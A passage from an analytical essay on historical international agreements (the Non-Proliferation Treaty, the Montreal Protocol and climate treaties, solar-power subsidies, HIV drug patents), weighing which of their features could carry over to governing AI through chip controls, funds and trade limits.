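The rival explanation is that alliances and superpower pressure held countries back. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but also had American protection. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to withdraw its support, and by early 1976 South Korea had ratified the NPT and dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but that from the late 1970s the threat of them discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting one.

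The two explanations fit together in South Korea's case. The treaty provided a rule and inspectors, and the United States provided the penalty. This also helps explain the exceptions. The United States was unwilling to press Israel hard enough to stop its nuclear weapons program and had little influence over North Korea. Without a powerful state that wanted to enforce it, a similar treaty would probably have achieved much less.

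Sharing civilian technology may have made it harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. A country with reactors and trained engineers can build a bomb more cheaply, and its government may be tempted to do so if it feels threatened. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

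Some of the causation may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Miller argued in a later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), that a power programme also makes a country easier to watch and gives it more to lose from sanctions. Help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processing of uranium and plutonium, carries much more risk than hospital equipment. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), linked IAEA fuel-cycle assistance to weapons programmes.

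### What poorer countries received

Article IV protects a country's right to peaceful nuclear technology, but it doesn't provide the money to buy it. In 2025 about thirty countries had working nuclear power stations, most of them rich or very large. Africa had one station, at Koeberg near Cape Town. This is mainly because a large reactor costs billions of dollars and can produce more electricity than a small country's grid can handle, not because of the treaty. Most of the income from building and fuelling reactors goes to firms, several of them state-owned, in a few supplier countries.

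The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps members with medicine, farming, water and energy. In the mid-2020s its main fund aimed to raise a little under €100 million a year in voluntary contributions for about 150 countries and territories, or roughly €650,000 each. That is enough to train a country's first cancer physicists but not to equip a national health service. In the same period, the agency spent more than €150 million a year on inspections.

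Radiotherapy, the treatment of cancer with radiation, has existed for more than a century. Yet when the IAEA launched its Rays of Hope cancer programme in 2022, more than twenty African countries had no radiotherapy machine. Almost all of them had been NPT members for decades.

Wasil and colleagues count the agency's help as an incentive to join the treaty, but India shows that a powerful country can do well outside it. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that refuse full inspections. India kept its weapons and gained the right to buy foreign reactors and fuel. Members that had given up the bomb to get the same access could reasonably feel cheated.

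### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

The nuclear powers have disarmed to some extent. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News. The United States and Russia hold about 90% of them. Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and the two countries agreed many of them in bilateral treaties, so the reduction is only partly due to the NPT.

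The last of those treaties, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other. The two countries paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. For the first time in over fifty years, the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out. China is also building up its arsenal quickly.

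NPT members met in New York that April for their five-yearly review conference. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The immediate dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

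Both countries had grounds for complaint. The IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement, and the American delegate said that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. But Iran had accepted limits and close monitoring under a 2015 deal with six powers, and Wasil and colleagues note that it was keeping to them when the United States pulled out in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits only after that. Another government could conclude that North Korea made the safer choice by leaving the treaty and building a bomb.

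*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that a single regional issue, Iran, deadlocked the conference, as regional issues had in 2015 and 2022, and that such meetings should not focus on them. Chatham House agrees that Iran was the main cause but thinks the talks might have failed anyway. It reports that the five nuclear-weapon states had already forced the removal of a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations. The United Nations lists other passages lost in redrafting, including criticism of growing arsenals and references to a successor to New START and to human control over nuclear weapons. So even if the conference had agreed on a text, it would have required less of the five states than the first draft did.

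The treaty's legal duties remain in force, and by the time of the conference only North Korea had left. But six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. The next review is due in 2031.

### What public campaigns achieved

Scientists who had worked on the bomb ran the first campaign. In 1945 and 1946 they organised groups, briefed politicians and helped to make international control official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe find that support for this policy was shallow. News of Soviet spying alarmed the public, and the scientists had to spend much of their energy on a separate fight to keep American nuclear research out of military hands.

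Protests against nuclear testing had a clearer result. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. Researchers in St Louis found rising amounts of radioactive strontium from fallout in children's baby teeth. In November 1961 about 50,000 American women joined a one-day strike for peace. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

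Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave campaigners much of the credit for moving the president towards the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments. The treaty dealt with the radioactive fallout that people had protested against but did not restrain the arms race. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the ban than before it.

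The freeze movement of the early 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot. Congress kept funding new missiles, but in 1987 President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with helping to push Reagan into talks. Others give more weight to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending.

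More recently, campaigners have worked with governments that have no nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty may strengthen the stigma attached to the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it binds only countries that had already renounced them. Campaigns have done best in nuclear-armed states whose voters felt directly threatened. Russia and China, which restrict protest, have had no comparable movement.

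### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and in both a few countries lead and fear being overtaken. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it does not hold, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

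Inspection is the clearest example. The IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium, so a theft leaves a gap in the recorded stock. A company that secretly copies a model to another data centre still has the original, so this kind of bookkeeping would not reveal the copy.

AI chips are a better match for uranium. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and inspectors can count them, so several works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips instead of software. But chips don't emit detectable radiation, and better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. A limit of 10,000 chips would therefore get looser over time unless governments kept lowering it, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

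AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. States owned and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, so the governments that negotiated the treaty also controlled the laboratories. Most advanced AI is developed by private firms, which have trade secrets to protect and shareholders to satisfy. A treaty would bind these firms only through national laws, and a government that depends on them for growth and military strength may be slow to enforce those laws. But many countries already license and inspect private nuclear operators, so private ownership doesn't make control impossible.

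A country would also give up more by renouncing frontier AI than by renouncing the bomb. A country without the bomb can still have nuclear power and radiotherapy, because inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material. With AI, the same model might be able to design both a medicine and a pathogen. A country that agreed not to build frontier models would lose the chance to earn money from them and would need foreign suppliers in order to use them. If those suppliers promise access in return, the history of the NPT gives the country good reason to ask for an agreement that specifies dates, amounts and a penalty for failing to deliver.

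The countries leading in AI may be the hardest to persuade. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. By then, extra warheads added little to their security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. There has also been no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. As long as the United States or China believes it can win a lasting lead, it has the same reason to refuse limits that American officials had in 1946, when they expected their nuclear monopoly to last a decade or more.

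## Ozone and climate: two environmental treaties compared

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, poorer countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and received little civilian technology in return. Later agreements to protect the ozone layer and the climate promised them money as well as technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost ended the use of the chemicals that destroy ozone. The climate agreements began in 1992, but global greenhouse gas emissions were still rising in 2024.

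Cass Sunstein, a law professor, notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, that the harm they do is hard to reverse, and that no country can make much progress alone. But the two treaties differ in what they require, who pays, and what a country loses by staying out.

### Deadlines, delays and trade limits

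The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the layer and break it down. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

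The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. But it let them tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by vote, without another round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year got at least ten years longer. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the treaty's panel of technical experts, gives their timetable for CFCs. They had to hold their use at its 1995–97 average from July 1999, cut it to 50% of that average by 2005 and 15% by 2007, and end it by 2010.

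This delay worked the way Kurzweil described for phones. Rich countries paid for the first, expensive replacements, and poorer ones could switch once these had improved. One drawback was that a country could earn a larger allowance by using more CFCs before 1998.

Members also limited trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 they could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell CFCs to them. They later stopped importing non-members' refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described this use of trade restrictions as novel. The restrictions kept CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty and made it expensive to stay out.

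### How India and China got a fund

In the late 1980s India and China had more than a third of the world's people but used only a few per cent of its CFCs, and most of their people had no refrigerator. If both countries had equipped their homes with CFC refrigerators, they could have cancelled out much of the reduction in CFC use elsewhere. The trade limits gave them little reason to worry, because they could make CFCs themselves and sell the refrigerators at home.

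Neither India nor China signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China called for an international fund in 1989, and in 1990 India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay for the replacements and hand over the technology. The United States resisted, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but dropped its opposition in June 1990. Members then agreed on a three-year Multilateral Fund of $160 million and promised another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

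The fund pays only the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If a factory would have spent $1 million on a new production line anyway, and a line without CFCs costs $1.4 million, the fund pays the $400,000 difference. According to TEAP, the fund also covers other costs, including training, patents and the early scrapping of equipment. Rich countries contribute according to their share of the UN budget, and none pays more than 22%. The fund doesn't pay for the part of a factory that belongs to a company from a rich country, so TEAP takes 15% off its estimates for manufacturing.

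Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund. If they vote, a proposal needs a majority in each group, so the donors cannot decide alone and no single country has a veto.

Technology was sometimes harder to get than money. Jayashree Watal, a former Indian trade negotiator, reported that Indian companies had asked to license the process for making HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators. The companies thought $2 million to $8 million was fair, but the supplier asked for $25 million. To offer a way around the patents, Greenpeace paid in 1992 for a prototype refrigerator that ran on hydrocarbons such as butane, and it let any manufacturer copy the design. Chinese companies were soon making it, some of them with the fund's help.

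### What the treaty has achieved

In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, said countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries. That averages about $31 million per country over 35 years, a small sum for ending the use of a class of industrial chemicals.

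If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The WMO (World Meteorological Organization) takes these dates from the 2022 scientific assessment. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, mainly because of the weather. Paul Newman of NASA's ozone research team estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

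An exemption in the treaty could delay the recovery. Members did not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because they expected only 0.5% to escape and thought demand would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found demand rose 163% between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6% was escaping. At that rate, recovery outside the polar regions would come about seven years later.

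Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, that air samples showed emissions of CFC-11 rising since about 2012, although every member should have stopped making it by 2010. National reports had left this out. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Air measurements now show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries report, but in November 2026 members agreed only to encourage voluntary data-sharing and ask for more analysis.

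Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main replacements for CFCs, don't harm ozone but do heat the planet. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs too, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In November 2026, allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reported that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

But donors are now giving less. In *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, allAfrica reported that TEAP had estimated the funding need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The $360 million in new contributions is almost a third less than in the previous three years and the smallest amount since the early 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation.

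### Why it worked

For the richest countries, the treaty's benefits far exceeded its cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone, the country would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Sunstein gives these figures great weight. They depend on how one values lives saved far in the future, but even one-fiftieth of the estimated benefit of acting alone would exceed the cost.

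In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the Montreal Protocol required. They concluded that the treaty largely required what governments would have done anyway. But their data ended in 1989. Self-interest may explain the early cuts in rich countries but not why nearly every developing country later gave up CFCs.

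Replacements for CFCs made the cuts cheap, and a few large producers could profit from selling them once governments banned CFCs. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when it expected no further regulation. It resumed the work in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of regulation therefore helped produce the substitutes, which in turn helped the treaty succeed.

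Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, gives the trade limits much of the credit for bringing in nearly every country. In the earlier example of the ten states, contributing left a state 2 worse off than staying out. Now suppose each state gains 0.5 from every state it trades with, and members refuse to trade with non-members. If seven others have joined, the next state can trade with seven partners by joining or two by staying out. Joining therefore adds 2.5 in trade, more than the loss of 2. If only six others have joined, joining adds 1.5, so the state stays out.

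Once seven states have joined, the rest want to join too, but seven have to join first. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Its threat to cut off trade with non-members was also credible, because doing so kept factories in those countries from undoing the members' own cuts.

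South Korea, which exported electronics and refrigerators, had much to lose from such a ban and joined in 1992. India and China stayed out while the trade limits were in force, and joined after the other members agreed to pay. So money probably mattered most for the two largest developing countries, and trade for smaller exporters. Their effects are hard to separate more exactly because members introduced the fund, the trade limits and the tighter deadlines within a few years of each other.

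### From Kyoto to Paris

Governments tried to repeat this success with climate change. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries and the European Community promised to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits, although one of them, China, became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide before 2008.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of this kind. By the estimates Sunstein used, Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of the damage from climate change are much higher, but each country can still free ride on other countries' emissions cuts. Andres (2023) notes that free riding is the explanation given for weak climate policy in much of the economics literature.

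Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving the treaty. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011, before the penalty could apply. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that the countries that stayed complied, though nine of them had to buy credits for cuts made elsewhere. Several former communist countries met their targets without effort because their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s.

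In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that tighter limits alone would not make Kyoto work, because a climate treaty must get countries both to join and to comply. He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The Kigali Amendment later took this approach for HFCs.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead brought in almost every country by letting each choose its own target. Members must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they are not legally required to meet their pledges. Outside experts check the reports, and every five years all members review their combined progress. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but cannot punish it.

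Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this method in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Groups of volunteers, playing for real money, set a common target, pledged an amount and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups also graded their members. Grading raised targets and pledges but made little difference to contributions. In *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (Inside Climate News), Barrett argued that the Paris Agreement does not assure countries that others will act too.

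A laboratory game leaves out elections, lawsuits and campaigners, all of which can make a government take its pledge more seriously. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming this century if countries fulfil their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies, down from 3–3.5°C when they adopted the Paris Agreement. Part of that improvement comes from cheaper clean technology that countries would have wanted anyway.

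Trade restrictions would be much harder to use for climate than for ozone, because only a few products contained CFCs, while almost every product involves some fossil fuel use. A country that blocked such imports would hurt its own consumers and risk retaliation, so Barrett warned that strong restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy.

Weaker penalties might be enough. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a common carbon price put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his model, a tariff of a few per cent sustained a large club with a modest carbon price, while a club without penalties collapsed. Under a narrower European Union scheme, importers of steel, cement and a few other goods have owed a charge since January 2026 for the carbon emitted in making them. India and China call this protectionism, and poor exporters may struggle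 even to document their emissions. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the scheme has no fund to cover the cost of compliance.

### What happened to the money

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so the donors met the goal two years late.

The charity Oxfam estimated in its *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2023* that the $83.3 billion was really worth only $21 billion to $24.5 billion. Much of the money was loans, which the OECD counts at full value. If a country borrows $100 million on terms that save it $30 million compared with an ordinary loan, the OECD counts $100 million and Oxfam counts roughly $30 million. Oxfam also counts only part of a project's budget if climate is a small part of the project's purpose. Oxfam's method is the better measure of what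 donors gave up, though the OECD's does show how much money they moved.

In 2024 governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, which appears in the agreement only as a wider ambition for all sources of finance. The following year's conference called for rich countries to at least triple what they provide for adaptation, such as flood defences, by 2035. It didn't specify a baseline, so the target could be $78 billion, three times what the UN Environment Programme counted for 2023, or about $120 billion, three times an earlier goal.

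Countries also agreed in 2022 to create a loss and damage fund, which helps after climate disasters that adaptation cannot prevent. By November 2026, it had received requests from 119 countries for about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Its first round of grants had a budget of $250 million. Donors to the Multilateral Fund could agree on what it costs to convert a factory and when the job is done. Climate finance has no comparable measure, and the sums are so much larger that donors have more to gain from counting their contributions generously.

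### The United States and the Antalya conference

The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. President Obama could join without asking the Senate partly because the targets were not binding, which also made it easy for President Trump to leave. President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered his government to leave the 1992 convention on which the agreement rests. The United States had already given up its seat on the board of the loss and damage fund and cancelled $4 billion in pledges to another climate fund. *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (Sunday Times, 2025) reported that the country sent no official delegation to that year's climate conference in Brazil.

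The United States remains in the ozone treaty and ratified its Kigali Amendment in 2022. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they had replacements for HFCs to sell. The country's different treatment of the ozone and climate treaties probably has more to do with that commercial interest than with any general American view of treaties.

In November 2026 governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for the next annual climate conference, COP31. They negotiated for almost 50 hours past the deadline and still failed to agree on a general political text, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C, the limit countries had aimed for in Paris, but did not mention fossil fuels. It endorsed capturing carbon dioxide from industry, which critics saw as an excuse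 to keep burning fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Hürriyet Daily News quotes sources in the Turkish presidency who said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then objected to passages on trade. The EU said it could not support a text that ignored fossil fuels and weakened earlier promises. An Indian research group, quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), complained that rich countries had blocked progress on finance. But it also reported that Saudi Arabia and Russia had opposed a separate decision on cutting emissions.

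Countries did adopt dozens of narrower decisions, including a two-year work programme on finance. But they set no baseline for tripling adaptation money, and negotiators dropped a target of at least $120 billion a year from the final draft, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Global Climate Agreement* (2026). Donors pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029. The conference works by consensus, which gives small island states a voice but also lets a few countries, such as oil exporters, block a text that most others would accept.

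### How solar panels became cheap

The largest practical benefit for poorer countries came mainly from outside the treaties. From 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone with solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. The initial rate of about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour was many times the market price, and electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. Demand for panels rose sharply, and Chinese companies built factories to meet it. One of the first, Suntech, belonged to an engineer who trained in Australia, and the city of Wuxi helped finance it. When European governments cut their subsidies after 2010, China began subsidising solar power at home on a large scale.

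Experience made panels cheaper. Each time the world doubled the total number it had installed, the price fell by about 20%. If $P_0$ is the starting price and $n$ the number of doublings,

$$P = P_0 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

Installed capacity rose from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to over 2,000 in 2024. Those eleven doublings should have cut the price to about 9% of its starting level. The price fell even further, partly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

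In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak and colleagues attributed about 60% of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. Publicly funded research accounted for much of the rest. So the price fell as Kurzweil expects of technology, but governments paid for much of the early demand that lowered it.

Access to solar power spread widely. *The First Evidence of a Take-off in Solar in Africa* (Ember, 2025) found that African countries imported 15 gigawatts of solar panels in the year to June 2025, 60% more than a year earlier. But China alone installed more than 270 gigawatts in 2024. A panel takes many years to repay its cost, so a buyer who must borrow at 20% interest may still be unable to afford one.

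Income from solar panels and control over their supply became concentrated in China. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of panel manufacture. Germany paid for much of the early growth but lost most of its own manufacturers. But a country that has bought panels can keep using them for decades even if China stops exporting, so China has less power over its customers than a company that provides AI through the internet.

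The treaties played a smaller part. Kyoto gave Germany a target and another reason to subsidise clean power, but Germany had passed its first law guaranteeing a price for renewable electricity in 1990, before any climate treaty existed. The anti-nuclear movement and the Green party, which entered government in 1998, probably mattered more than the treaties.

Kyoto allowed rich countries to pay for emissions cuts in poorer ones instead of making them at home, but much of the early money became a windfall for a few chemical companies and the governments that taxed them. Factories that made a common refrigerant also produced HFC-23, and they could earn credits by destroying it. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that destroying the gas would cost about €100 million, while the credits could be worth up to €4.7 billion. Some factories could earn almost twice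 as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

Cheap solar power also weakens the incentive to free ride. If new technology cut the cost of contributing in the ten-state example from 3 to 0.8, less than the 1 that a state gets back from its own contribution, every state would gain by contributing even if no other did. The United States was in that position with CFCs from the beginning.

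### What could carry over to AI

A treaty on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's rule that it takes effect only once enough of the important countries have joined. But if the United States has about 75% of AI computing power and China 15%, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, the United States could meet a threshold of two-thirds of computing power by itself. The threshold would have to be above 85% to require both countries.

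A fund for AI, such as the one proposed at the UN, could also work like the Multilateral Fund, with a list of costs it will pay, a body of experts to estimate them, and equal votes for donors and recipients. A promise of a stated number of computing hours by a certain date would be easier to check than a promise to "mobilise" money. Donors could still pay less than the experts recommend, as they did in Kigali.

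Trade limits might work in an AI treaty because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But the same limits could help those companies and their governments keep the technology to themselves. The Montreal Protocol guarded against this by letting any country join, and even a non-member could trade freely if it showed it was following the rules. An AI treaty would similarly need to guarantee chip sales to any country that accepts its safety rules. But the threat of losing access to chips would have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

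Other parts of the ozone treaty's success would be hard to repeat with AI. Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, but nobody has a safer substitute that offers all the advantages of the most powerful AI. Scientists can detect secret CFC production in another country by measuring its traces in the air, but they could not detect secret AI training this way.

Sharing AI would also require funding for longer than phasing out CFCs did. A factory has to stop using CFCs only once, and then the Multilateral Fund's work there is finished. Countries that depend on foreign AI would need computing power and newer models every year, so donors would have to keep paying, which they have struggled to do for the climate.

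## HIV drugs and Covid vaccines: access to patented medicine

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to make and sell a product, usually for twenty years. Drug companies argue that they could not recover the cost of research without this right, but it also lets them charge prices that most of the world's people cannot pay. Campaigners and poorer countries have challenged drug patents in two recent epidemics. They won cheap HIV treatment for millions of people, though years late. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they got a narrow change to the patent rules in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce.

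### HIV treatment before 2001

In 1996 researchers reported that three drugs taken together could stop HIV from multiplying. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than 40% the next year. But the combination cost at least $10,000 per patient a year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa. Only 611,000 people worldwide were on treatment in 2000 (Burrone, Gotham and colleagues, 2019, *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines*).

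Drug companies feared that selling drugs cheaply in Africa would undercut their prices in rich countries, so they charged similar prices everywhere. *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases* notes that, relative to average income, HIV drugs cost more in South Africa than in Sweden or the United States in 1998.

New trade rules threatened to keep drug prices high. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) explains that a 1994 agreement required many developing countries to grant patents on medicines for the first time. This agreement, known as TRIPS, binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). India had until 2005 to comply fully. Since the early 1970s it had granted patents only on ways of making a drug, so an Indian company could legally sell a copy if it found another way to make it.

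Some officials doubted that HIV treatment could work in Africa. In 2001 Andrew Natsios, the head of the American aid agency USAID, said that many Africans did not use clocks and so could not take pills at set times. But when Edward Mills and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2006, they found that 77% of African patients took their pills reliably enough, compared with 55% of North American ones.

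### How the price fell

In 1997 South Africa passed a law that let its health minister import brand-name medicines from countries where they were cheaper. Drug companies sued the following year, and 39 were taking part by the time the case reached court. They argued that the law gave the minister almost unlimited power over patents. The American government backed them and threatened South Africa with trade penalties. In June 1999 AIDS activists began disrupting Vice-President Al Gore's presidential campaign events, and by September the United States had dropped the threat.

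South Africans with HIV had formed a movement, the Treatment Action Campaign, in December 1998. Its best-known leader, Zackie Achmat, had HIV and refused to take the drugs until public hospitals supplied them. When the case opened in March 2001, the judge let the campaign take part, and it submitted evidence from patients and doctors. The companies now had to answer questions about their prices and research costs, while protesters in several countries accused them of putting profits before lives. The companies dropped the case on 19 April.

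By then the Indian company Cipla had shown how cheap the drugs could be. In February 2001 it offered a three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year and to governments for $600. Brand-name companies had begun to offer discounts in 2000 and soon cut prices below $1,000 for some combinations.

| Date | Three-drug treatment | Price per patient a year |
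|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | Brand-name drugs at the usual price | $10,000 or more |
| September 2000 | Cipla's first offer | $800 |
| February 2001 | Cipla's offer to Médecins Sans Frontières | $350 |
| October 2003 | Indian and South African generics, in a deal by the Clinton Foundation | About $140 |
| 2017 | A newer and better combination in one pill | About $75 |
| 2025 | The same pill | Under $40 |

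Between early 2000 and February 2001, the lowest price of HIV drugs fell by more than 95%, far more than Kurzweil's rule of 50% a year would predict. The price fell because a second seller entered the market, not because the drugs had improved. This shows that manufacturing had accounted for only a small part of the old price.

't Hoen and colleagues credit a worldwide political campaign with removing barriers to generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name medicines. Several of these writers worked for organisations that took part in the campaign, but independent data support what they say about price. *HIV/AIDS Drugs for Sub-Saharan Africa* (Chien, 2007) examined 2,162 orders placed between January 2004 and March 2006. Generic companies supplied 63% of the drugs, at about a third of the brand-name price on average. India made 85% of these generics.

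In 2001, Amir Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White argued that poverty and a lack of aid did more than patents to keep people in Africa from HIV treatment. They checked 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries and found patents in only about a fifth of the possible combinations of drug and country. But South Africa, which had more people with HIV than almost any other country and the continent's strongest drug industry, had patents on 13 of the 15. A patent in one large market can also deter a generic company from building a factory there that would have supplied neighbouring countries.

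### The Doha Declaration and compulsory licences

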